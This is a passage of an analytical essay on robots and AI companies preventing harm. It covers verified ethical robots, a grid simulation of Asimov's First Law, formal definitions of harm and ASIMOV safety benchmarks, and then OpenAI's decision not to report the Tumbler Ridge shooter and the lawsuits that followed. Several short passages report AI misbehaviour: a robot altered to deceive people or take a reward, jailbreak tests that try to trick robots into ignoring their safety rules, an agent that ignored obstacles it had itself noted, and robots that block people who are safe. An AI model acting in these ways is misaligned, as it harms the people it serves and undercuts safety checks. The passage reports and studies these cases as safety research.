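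Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this method to a simplified version of the e-puck experiment. A five-by-five grid had a hole in the centre, with a robot and two humans on one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole. The checks gave mixed results:

- The robot always reached its destination.
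- The team could not prove that the humans never fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a human it needed to reach.
- If the robot's program registered that a human was in danger and that there was a safe path to them, it never went on to register that this human had fallen.
- The first human never fell into the hole, but the second fell with a probability of about 72%.

The 72% figure depends on details of the model. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which put the hole between it and the second human whenever both humans were in danger. A random choice among equally good squares would have changed the result. The model's humans also moved differently from the laboratory stand-ins, which drove steadily toward the hole. Neither moved the way people walk, so the figure is little help in estimating how often a real robot would fail.

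The team also checked the consequence engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes, in which the human or the robot either fell or had a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. The engine never chose an action that it predicted would let the human fall unless it predicted the same for the other three.

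This second proof needs no assumptions about how people walk, only because it takes the predictions as given. It shows that the engine ranks outcomes in the intended order, whether or not it predicts them correctly. The engine therefore does what would be best if its predictions were true, which is roughly what the subjective view of duty requires, and Kiesewetter's objection to that view applies here too. A robot whose broken camera never registered anyone in danger would still pass the test while people fell into the hole.

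Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, acknowledge this limit. In an unpredictable world, they write, "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", but only that it acts for the right reasons. They built what they believed was the first formally verified ethical robot, again using NAOs, and listed its assumptions about the human:

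- The human walks in a straight line.
- The human is always heading for an object in the arena.
- The human does not know which objects are dangerous.
- The human stops when the robot is within half a metre.

Under the third assumption, this robot can block everyone who approaches a dangerous object. It doesn't need to find out what they know, so it avoids the problem that Mill's officer faces at the bridge.

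The team handled errors in the other predictions well by having the robot prefer, while the human was still far from danger, a meeting point where it expected to arrive well before the human did. The robot was then already standing in the human's path when they met, whereas without this rule it misjudged travel times and reached the human from the side. But the robot gained the extra time by choosing a point farther along the path, so it stopped the human much closer to the danger. If the human had walked faster than expected or failed to stop, the robot would have had less room to try again.

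The robot also kept a log of the options it considered, how it compared them and why it chose one. A log like this would let investigators see what the robot had predicted before an accident, without having to reconstruct it as the judges in Kurt did.

Even this small system was hard to verify. Each proof took less than a minute when the robot had two options, but when it had three, the team gave up on the first attempt after a week. They succeeded after adding assumptions about how the options compared, for example that if one option was safer than a second and the second was safer than a third, the first was safer than the third. Each proof then took 64 to 77 hours. A real robot would have far more than three options, though engineers might not have to use the same slow method.

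### Where the research stands

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) programmed a NAO robot to help a stand-in choose the correct button in a game. They then changed one line of code to make the robot take the reward for itself or point to the wrong button. A robot that can predict what will harm people can use the same predictions to harm them.

This finding changed Winfield's mind about using such robots. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he wrote that he had once thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but now seriously doubted that anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, because unscrupulous people might tamper with it. That is a strong reason to secure the software, but not clearly a reason to leave it out, because someone able to rewrite a driverless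 car's program could make it dangerous even if it had no ethical rules. The better argument for leaving it out is that a machine that models people's goals and weaknesses can deceive them in ways that a simpler one cannot.

By 2019, Winfield, Michael and colleagues could find only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in restricted laboratory settings. Winfield wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and probably would not be for some years. He meant robots that reason explicitly about ethical rules. Many ordinary machines have safety features that prevent harm without such reasoning.

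Researchers are still working on how to specify and check ethical reasoning in machines, the focus of the third EurAI-sponsored *International Workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR)*, which was scheduled for Manchester in November 2026. Formal methods can show that a robot applies its rules correctly, but the robot still needs accurate information about the people around it. Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out that a robot must recognise that someone is at risk and what the risk is, and that this is difficult even in a controlled setting. A step that is harmless to a fit adult may be dangerous to a frail one, and a care robot may not need to intervene if a nurse is in the room.

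## A simulated robot that cannot know where a person is going

Vanderelst and Winfield's NAO robot could tell from the stand-in's gaze where the stand-in was going. *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017), by a group of master's students at the University of Bergen and their supervisor, Marija Slavkovik, describes a simulated robot that never finds out where the person it protects is trying to go.

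### The grid and the lava

The simulation takes place on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of which are lava. The person and the robot each take the shortest route to their own goal, but the person's route may cross lava, while the robot's never does. Both move one tile at a time, horizontally or vertically, and the person moves first in each turn. Because they are equally fast, the robot can't catch up with someone ahead of it. The NAO rescuer, by contrast, could walk more than twice as fast as the person's stand-in.

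The students had to turn Asimov's words into conditions a program could check. The robot injures a person if it moves onto their tile, and it allows harm if it lets them step onto lava. "Inaction" means making no attempt to stop them. The robot stops people by standing in their way.

An ethical layer modelled on Vanderelst and Winfield's checks the robot's plan before each move. The program has a map of the lava, but its only information about the person is which way they are facing and how many tiles they are from the lava. Six tiles counts as low danger, and four or fewer as high danger. When there is only one person to protect, the robot sets out as soon as the danger reaches low.

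In the run the students illustrate, the robot heads for its own goal until the person has made four moves, then turns aside, blocks the person, and later continues to its goal. The positions below are invented but follow the same timing. The person starts in row 8, column 2, and walks right toward a lava tile in column 12. The robot starts in row 12, column 13, and walks left.

| Turn | Person's column | Tiles from lava | Robot's column and row | Robot's action |
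|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 12, 12 | Continues to its goal |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 11, 12 | Continues to its goal |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 10, 12 | Continues to its goal |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 10, 11 | Turns toward the person's row |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 10, 10 | Keeps going |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 10, 9 | Keeps going |
| 7 | 9 | 3 | 10, 8 | Blocks the person |

If the robot had waited until the person was four tiles from the lava, it would have been in column 8 by then, level with the person but four rows away. It could not have got in front of the person, who would have stepped onto the lava on turn 10.

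### Three ways the rescue goes wrong

The direction a person faces can be misleading, because nobody on this grid can walk diagonally. Suppose a person in column 8 of row 8 heads for lava in column 12 of row 12 by alternating between moving right and moving up. The lava is never straight ahead of them as they walk, because it is in a higher row whenever they face right and in a column further right whenever they face up. After seven moves they are directly below the lava, facing right. A robot that relied only on the direction they faced would have no warning before their eighth move took them into it.

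The students therefore made the robot take account of how close the person was to lava. This catches some zigzag routes, but it also causes false alarms when people are only passing by. In one variation, they reduced the lava to two tiles and moved the person's goal two tiles north, so the person would never touch the lava. The robot still tried to block the way, although this did not break the First Law because nobody was hurt.

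In a second scenario, the students put two people and a robot on a smaller grid, based on the one that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had used. A person one tile from the lava counted as in high danger, and a person two tiles away as in low danger. The robot treated each person as endangered until it saved them, they reached their goal or they died. It went first to whoever was in greater danger, and if the danger was equal, it chose the last person on its list. In the run the students illustrate, the robot failed to save the second person.

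A fixed order prevents the dithering that ruined many of the e-puck's rescues. But helping people in high danger first is a mistake if they are about to step onto the lava. The robot can no longer block them, because the only tile in front of them is lava, which it will not enter. It might still have time to block someone two tiles away. The students suggest that a future robot could sacrifice itself by standing on the lava, and then it would make sense to help the people in high danger first.

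### Moving the danger threshold

Alvarez and colleagues note that a shorter danger distance makes the robot more likely to react too late, while a longer one makes it more likely to interfere with people who are safe.

Suppose 100 people walk along a row toward lava. Ten will walk into it, and the other 90 will stop short, ten at each distance from one to nine tiles away from it. When the alarm is raised for the ten who will walk in, the robot is between one and ten moves from the last safe tile, with one case at each distance. If the alarm is raised when a person is six tiles from the lava, the robot can make five moves before the person reaches the last safe tile, so it saves five of the ten.

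| Threshold | Chance that a flagged person will walk into lava | People saved | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 11% | 7 | 3 | 80 |
| 6 tiles | 14% | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| 4 tiles | 20% | 3 | 7 | 40 |
| 2 tiles | 33% | 1 | 9 | 20 |

As with earthquake warnings, the robot becomes more certain of the danger as it has less time to prevent it. Saving each additional person means ten more false alarms, so the best threshold depends on how much harm a needless block does.

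The robot could do better by treating setting out and blocking as separate decisions. The students suggest that it could observe a person for as long as is safe before interfering. In the example, it could start walking when someone was eight tiles from the lava, wait beside the last safe tile, and step onto it only when the person was two tiles away. It would still save seven people but block only 20 safe people instead of 80. The other 60 might dislike finding a robot waiting near their path, and the robot would get little of its own work done.

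### Whether any robot could obey the First Law

Alvarez and colleagues conclude that the First Law requires more than a robot can do. People can change their minds even after a robot has correctly predicted where they meant to go, so any rescue plan has only some probability of working. They think this may be good enough for a utilitarian, but not for a law that allows no failures.

That depends on what "through inaction" means. In the students' program, a robot is inactive only if it doesn't try to stop the person. A robot that sets out at once and arrives too late has tried, so by this definition it has obeyed the law. But taking one step in the right direction would also count as trying. The students ask how much effort should be enough but don't answer the question.

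Under a rule to take reasonable care, similar to the one applied to therapists after Tarasoff, the robot would have to do what a well-designed robot would do with the same information. If it set out in good time and the person suddenly changed direction, it would have complied even if the person died. Such a rule avoids the objection because it doesn't require certainty. It would also have to take into account the burden on people the robot blocks needlessly, which the First Law leaves out.

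But somebody still has to decide what care is reasonable. This robot always sets out at the distance in its program, so it can't be careless one afternoon the way a crossing warden can. Any carelessness belongs to the engineers who chose the distance, or who tested the robot only on people walking in straight lines. They could at least test its decisions separately from how those decisions turn out. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeActBench, a test from outside robotics that assesses whether the evidence available at the time justified an action, whatever the outcome.

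The students' second complaint is that a robot could obey the First Law by refusing to let people leave the house, or by frightening them into staying there. Ordering the robot to stop would not help, because the First Law takes priority over obedience. The students are right that the law leaves out liberty, but locking people in would not satisfy the law. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites National Safety Council figures showing nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically more than half of such deaths happen at home, from causes such as falls, poisoning and choking. This does not make home more dangerous than the street, because people spend so much time there. But a robot bound by an absolute law would have to prevent the deaths at home as well, so it would also have to lock the kitchen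 and the bathroom.

Alvarez and colleagues would rule out such behaviour by widening "harm" to include the loss of autonomy, and perhaps of privacy and fairness. People disagree about these things, and some would welcome help that others would consider interference. Users would therefore have to set part of the definition themselves, and the law would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

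Instead of widening the definition of harm, engineers could keep a narrow one, such as bodily injury, and separately limit what the robot may do to prevent it. For example, the robot might be allowed to warn any adult but never to lock a door. Mill's rules for the unsafe bridge work this way, since he limits the use of force without claiming that being seized is the same kind of harm as drowning. The robot's rules would be longer than Asimov's, but an engineer could test each of them.

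### Defining harm by what would otherwise have happened

Computer scientists had raised these difficulties long before the students built their grid. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, asked four questions:

1. How can engineers define harm formally?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without needing an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should an agent do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm?
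4. When should an agent prevent a person from harming herself?

The grid experiment largely avoids the last question, because the simulated person takes no account of lava and so never chooses to risk it.

Researchers have since proposed formal answers to the first question. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. If the person's actual outcome is worth U and the default outcome would have been worth D, then

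**harm = D − U if D is greater than U, and otherwise 0.**

Suppose reaching a safe goal on time is worth 10 to someone, and reaching it late because a robot stood in the way is worth 9. The robot has done her 1 unit of harm. So the definition can count needless interference as harm without listing autonomy separately, provided these numbers reflect what she wants. The robot would have to find out what she wants, and Feinberg's work on risk shows how hard it is for a stranger to judge what a goal is worth to someone else.

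The choice of default matters even more. If the default is doing nothing, a robot that watches someone walk into lava counts as doing no harm, because D and U are the same. The definition then covers the First Law's ban on injuring people, but not its ban on allowing harm through inaction. To cover both, the robot's designers would have to compare what it did with the best thing it could have done.

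Comparing outcomes can also fail when two dangers overlap. If a robot pushes someone onto a lava tile that she was about to step onto anyway, she would have died without the push, so the comparison shows no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a formal theory of causation to determine whether the agent's conduct caused the bad outcome. It also compares the outcome with a default level of wellbeing, which depends on the circumstances. Under this approach, the robot that stands and watches can count as having harmed someone if people in its care can normally expect to survive.

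These definitions are useful for judging an action once the facts are known. Before acting, the robot has to estimate what would happen if it didn't act, and a successful block removes the best evidence for checking that estimate. If the robot blocks a person three tiles from the lava, no one can observe whether she would have stopped at two. The students knew which of their robot's interventions were false alarms only because they had programmed the person's route. The engineers of a real robot could count its misses from accident reports, but they would have much more trouble counting its false alarms.

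### Keeping people's options open

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggest that a robot should instead try to preserve people's ability to act, which they call *empowerment*. Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* explains that opening a locked door for someone increases her empowerment, restraining her reduces it for a while, and seriously injuring her could remove it altogether. A robot would usually avoid pushing people, but it could push someone out of the way of a falling object. It would not confine people to protect them, because that would take away most of their options.

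This approach deals well with the robot that locks everyone indoors, and it doesn't require engineers to list every kind of harm in advance. But the robot at the edge of the lava still has to predict what the person will do. A count of tiles is enough to show this problem, although Salge and Polani's measure is more sophisticated.

In open space on the students' grid, a person who can make up to two moves can end up on any of 13 tiles, including the one she started on. If a robot stands directly beside her, she can reach only 11. If she dies, she can reach none. Let p be the probability that she will walk into lava. Blocking her preserves more options on average when

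11 > 13(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 2 ÷ 13, or about 15%. With the invented walkers above, the robot would leave people alone at six tiles from the lava, where the danger was 14%, and block them at four tiles, where it was 20%.

The probability at which the robot should block her also depends on the time horizon. From the centre of the grid she could reach 113 tiles in seven moves, or 110 with the robot beside her, because she would have time to walk around it. The robot should then block her at any probability above 3 ÷ 113, or about 2.7%. A robot that looks further ahead would therefore interfere on much weaker evidence, because a brief obstruction removes a smaller share of her options over a longer period, while death still removes all of them. That may be reasonable for a single block, but it is less attractive if the robot blocks the same person every time she goes near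 a stove.

### What robots run by large AI models can foresee

Unlike the grid robot, which began with a map of every danger, a robot in a kitchen has no such map, so engineers now use large AI models, trained on text, images and video, to recognise dangers that nobody has listed. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well these models do this. For the second version, Jindal and colleagues used reports of real injuries from about 100 American hospitals. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to predict the likely injury, its severity, and whether telling the grandmother at once would help.

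In September 2025, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely type of injury in about 92% of the written scenarios. They were less reliable at judging the effect of a proposed action, where the top score was 74%, and how severe the danger would be afterwards, where it was 66%.

Recognising danger on video was harder still. The team used an AI video generator to turn injury reports into 287 clips, each five to ten seconds long, in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. Accuracy was lower than on the written scenarios, by 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 27% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and a smaller amount for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

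The models also had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Five people marked that moment in each clip, and the team discarded clips on which the five disagreed too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and was within half a second in 56% of the clips. In an example on Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* page, a child is near an electrical outlet, and the model puts the last chance to prevent a shock at 3.5 seconds into the video.

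An average error of 0.75 seconds is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the robot acted too early or too late. The direction matters because acting 0.75 seconds late lets the person get hurt, while acting equally early interrupts them slightly too soon. Jindal and colleagues partly addressed this by separating early answers from late ones, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer earlier than GPT-5.

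Two other features make the test easier than a real rescue. A model that receives a whole clip can use the ending to work out when the danger became serious, as a judge can after a killing, but a robot in a kitchen has to act before it knows the ending. The last moment to act also depends on the rescuer as well as the danger. In the grid example, four tiles was too late only because the robot was far from the person's path.

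The clips are also of little use for measuring false alarms, since they show situations that turn dangerous. Most children who walk past an outlet do not put anything in it. To find out how often a model would interfere needlessly, researchers would need many hours of video in which nothing dangerous happens.

Google's newer models can follow events as they unfold. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model, released in July, that monitors live video and directs a separate model controlling the robot's movements. It can pick out the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. These figures are for tracking a robot's progress with its own task, so the error is not comparable with the 0.75 seconds on the injury clips. Hansen and Xu highlight safety improvements in following safety instructions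 and detecting people nearby. The model stops a humanoid robot when someone comes close and lets it resume when the area is clear.

Stopping protects people from the robot, but not from other dangers. A care robot that froze whenever a resident came near could not catch one who was falling. On the students' grid, a robot that stopped would let the person walk into the lava.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a test, ASIMOV-Agentic, that comes closer to the problem of uncertainty. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help is a good way to avoid a false alarm if there is time, but a robot may have only a second or two to act when a child reaches for an outlet.

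In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company also published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether robotic systems resist attempts to trick them into ignoring their safety rules. Another Google DeepMind model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of the time. This resistance is valuable protection against people who want to misuse a robot, but the benchmark does not measure whether the robot would notice someone about to be hurt by accident.

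Robots can already foresee some purely physical dangers, at least in simulation. In *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), a robot approaches a ceiling fixture that is coming loose. If its prediction system is off, it continues underneath and the fixture hits it, but if the system is on, it brakes before the fixture falls and later drives around the debris. The robot is protecting itself, but the same prediction could help it protect someone walking beside it. A person's movements are harder to predict than a loose fixture's because people can change their minds.

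A robot can recognise a danger without acting on it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an AI agent that mentioned the obstacles around it in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. In another set of simulated tests, robot controllers that completed more than 90% of their tasks still did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts.

In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That excludes many of the places where a robot that prevented accidents would be most useful.

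Even a small error rate would matter in a care home. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. A care-home robot that judged 10,000 times a day whether a resident was about to be hurt, and raised a false alarm 1% of the time, would interrupt residents who were in no danger about 100 times a day.

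## OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the duty to warn police

A company that runs a chatbot has little evidence about its users beyond what they type. In June 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide whether one user's messages were alarming enough to report to the Canadian police. It did not report them, and more than seven months later the user killed eight people.

### From the ban to the shooting

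The account belonged to a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI's automated system flagged it for human review. About a dozen employees reviewed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), and some recommended telling the police. The company's leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet a "higher threshold", and OpenAI banned the account instead.

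On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and told them about it.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, that in June OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. She added that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account to the police. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026).

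The threshold tested both how likely the user was to carry out a plan (credibility) and how soon (imminence). If "imminent" meant within a few days, an employee who had foreseen the whole attack in June would still have had no grounds under the policy for calling the police. That would be perverse, since the police can do more with seven months' notice than with a day's. The UK Supreme Court avoided this result in the Rabone case by counting a risk as immediate if it is present and continuing.

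One reason for an imminence test is that many people who are angry in June have calmed down by February. But a test of probability already takes this into account, because the chance that someone will calm down makes the harm less likely. Laura Osman (2026) reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* that Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, complained about how OpenAI assessed both credibility and imminence.

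It is less clear that a call would have saved anyone. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the attack could have been prevented. He may be right, but campus police interviewed Tatiana Tarasoff's killer after his therapist wrote to them, and they let him go. The police in Tumbler Ridge would have had to do something in June that still made a difference in February, such as removing guns from the house. OpenAI could not know whether they would, but nothing else it could do was likely to protect anyone. Banning the user's account blocked only that account and cut off the company's best source of further evidence about her.

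### Criteria without a target, means or timing

O'Leary explained that users who are planning violence may not discuss its target, means and timing with ChatGPT, so the new criteria allow for a referral without them. OpenAI made the change "several months" before her letter. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when reporters asked for the date. The date matters because if the new criteria were already in force while the user had the second account, OpenAI's later failure was not finding that account, which better criteria could not have prevented.

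Dropping the three details should reduce misses and increase false alarms. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate by how much, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 of the users will attack someone. Most of the 20 never give a full plan, and some people who do give one are only fantasising.

| Criteria | Accounts referred | Correct | False alarms | Attackers missed | Share correct |
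|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing required | 50 | 5 | 45 | 15 | 10% |
| Flexible | 600 | 12 | 588 | 8 | 2% |

The company should judge the change to flexible criteria by the referrals it adds, even though those criteria do poorly in the last column. Of the 550 added referrals, 7 are correct, or about 1.3%. By the break-even formula, the change is worthwhile if a correct referral does at least about 78 times as much good as a needless one does harm. That is probably true if the police respond with a polite conversation, but it is much less clear if they break down doors, and 543 more people who were never going to hurt anyone would face that response.

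O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the June account is weak evidence that the new criteria are good. Any criteria would catch this case if they were loose enough. The company also gave the assurance after the killings, when hindsight made the warning signs easier to see. To assess the criteria, Canadians would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI would refer under them.

The employees who disagreed in June may have read the evidence the same way. Without an agreed threshold, a dozen reviewers could easily estimate the same risk but disagree about whether it was high enough to warn the police, much as the paediatricians disagreed about what counts as a "reasonable suspicion" of child abuse.

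### What a reviewer knows and what a therapist knows

In some ways OpenAI is better informed than a therapist. Its reviewers have an exact record of what the user typed, while a therapist relies on notes and memory. People may also type things they would be ashamed to say to another person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that a message can seem harmless by itself but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. A therapist who sees a patient for an hour a week will miss some of those patterns.

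But OpenAI's reviewers have never met the user, so they may not be able to tell whether someone describing a shooting is planning one, writing a thriller or trying to provoke the chatbot. OpenAI limits how much information about users its reviewers can see, which protects privacy but also removes context that might explain an alarming message. A therapist can ask a patient whether he owns a gun, notice that he is drunk and read his medical records, while a reviewer usually has only the transcript of a conversation that has already ended.

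The therapist also starts with a much smaller group of people, all of whom have come for help with their mental health. If a patient seems dangerous, the therapist can see him more often or try to have him admitted to hospital, while OpenAI can close an account or tell somebody else.

Sometimes people outside the chat supply the missing context. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman identified as Doe, who alleges that she reported a user to OpenAI. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but neither restricted his account nor followed up. Police later arrested the man, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is true, OpenAI knew who was in danger and had evidence from outside the chat. Its position would then be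 closer to that of David Goldstein, the Los Angeles therapist whose patient's father told him of a threat, and OpenAI would have a weaker excuse if it argued that the transcript was ambiguous.

### A billion users and 200 referrals

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, automated systems flag accounts, trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, and investigators examine a smaller number of serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health experts when a case is difficult. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

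Suppose the service has one billion users and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, will seriously attack someone this year after giving some sign of it in a chat. Suppose also that the automated system flags 90% of those 1,000 and 0.1% of everyone else, and that each later stage keeps 80% of the real cases and 1% of the others.

| Stage | Will attack | Will not attack | Share who will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
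| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged automatically | 900 | 999,999 | 0.09% |
| Kept after staff review | 720 | 10,000 | 6.7% |
| Kept after investigation | 576 | 100 | 85% |

The automated system is far more accurate than any tool for predicting violence described above, yet more than 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless. A law that required companies to send every automated flag to the police would produce a million reports a year from this one service. The later stages make the referrals much more accurate in the table, but this depends on the assumption that investigators are as good at clearing the remaining 10,000 harmless users as the first reviewers were at clearing a million. They are probably worse, because those users' messages have already fooled trained staff and the investigators are reading largely the same messages. If the investigators wrongly kept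 30% of these users instead of 1%, the company would make 3,576 referrals, of which 16% would be correct.

OpenAI's real number is much smaller than that. The company reported over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, in a post of 30 October quoted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI described the referrals as "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". At that rate it would make a little over 800 a year, fewer than one for every million users in the invented example. If 16% of 800 referrals were correct, they would identify about 130 of the 1,000 attackers. Even if all 800 were correct, OpenAI would miss 200 attackers.

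But the number alone cannot show whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the post doesn't break the number down by outcome or country, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. The report would be most useful if it included what the police found when they followed up each referral and a sample of cases that investigators decided not to refer.

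Even good follow-up would leave some cases unresolved. One of the two examples that OpenAI linked to was the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the man was planning a murder, but if he wasn't, it led to the detention of an innocent man. The son's survival doesn't show which is true, just as a blocked walker's survival doesn't show that she would have stepped into the lava.

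The case also weakens the Tarasoff majority's argument that a needless warning is tolerable because it does not take away a patient's liberty. That may be true of a telephone call to a potential victim, but a referral to the police can lead directly to detention, and the company that makes the referral cannot control what the police do.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that the company sent to the American clearing house for such reports between January and June 2026. The average of about 63,000 a quarter is more than 300 times the number of police referrals over violence. The difference has more to do with what OpenAI has to know before reporting than with how seriously it takes each harm. An illegal image is evidence of a crime that has already happened, and software can match it against a database of known images. A violent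 message may express a plan, a story or a bad mood, so deciding whether to report it requires predicting what the user will do.

### The lawsuits

In April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman over the shooting. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September from people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia and the local school board filed their own on 21 September, seeking the cost of policing, health care and a replacement school.

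All the suits are in federal court in California. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026), a cybersecurity consultant, counts eight claims in the province's complaint, the first of which relies on the Tarasoff ruling. The province alleges that reviewers recognised a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused. When the province sued, no court had applied Tarasoff's duty to an AI company or tested the allegations about who knew what.

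The main obstacle for the province is that the court in Tarasoff based the duty on a therapist's special relationship with a patient, not on foresight alone. OpenAI could argue that it is more like a neighbour who overhears a threat. The province could answer that the company chose to monitor its users for violence, employed people to judge what it found, and could cut off users' access. That makes OpenAI more involved than a neighbour, though much less involved than a therapist.

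A second difficulty is that the 1976 ruling judged therapists by the standards of their profession, and people who review chatbot conversations have no established profession to set any. Justice Mosk's complaint about clairvoyance would therefore apply more strongly to them. The later California law that limits the duty to communicated threats protects psychotherapists and does not mention chatbot companies. If a court applied the 1976 rule to OpenAI without similar limits, the company could owe a wider duty than a therapist does, despite knowing each person less well.

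The province has other claims that depend less on Tarasoff. One is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and refer them to the police, then did so carelessly. To succeed, the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do this, which would be hard if the police did not know the company was looking for threats. Another drawback of the claim is that a company could avoid this liability by making no such promise and not looking for threats at all.

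Some of the claims say that OpenAI contributed to the harm, rather than that it failed to prevent it. One family's complaint alleges that the shooting was an "entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices", because OpenAI built a model that reinforced users' violent thoughts. If a court accepted that, OpenAI could no longer defend itself as a bystander who failed to step in. It would have needed to foresee only that its product would make some users more dangerous, without having to identify this particular user.

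OpenAI had not answered these claims on their merits when British Columbia sued. It says it will do so in the appropriate forum, which it considers to be British Columbia. Its arguments in another case suggest what it might say. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University, and one victim's widow sued OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A company spokesman quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

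The widow's complaint relies on foreseeability. According to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), she argues that ChatGPT, and by extension OpenAI, "should have realized" that the gunman's messages would lead to mass casualties. But it is not obvious that a company knows everything its software has processed. If it did, OpenAI would know everything that hundreds of millions of people type and could never plead ignorance. A better test is whether a reasonable company would have built a system that alerted an employee to those messages. The fault would then lie with whoever designed the monitoring, just as the crossing warden's employer might be at fault for ignoring the fact that attention lapses.

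OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known of the danger in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its system brought the messages to employees' attention and some employees reportedly foresaw violence. The company can still argue that a reasonable reader could have judged the risk to be low, a defence that the Tarasoff majority expressly left open to therapists.

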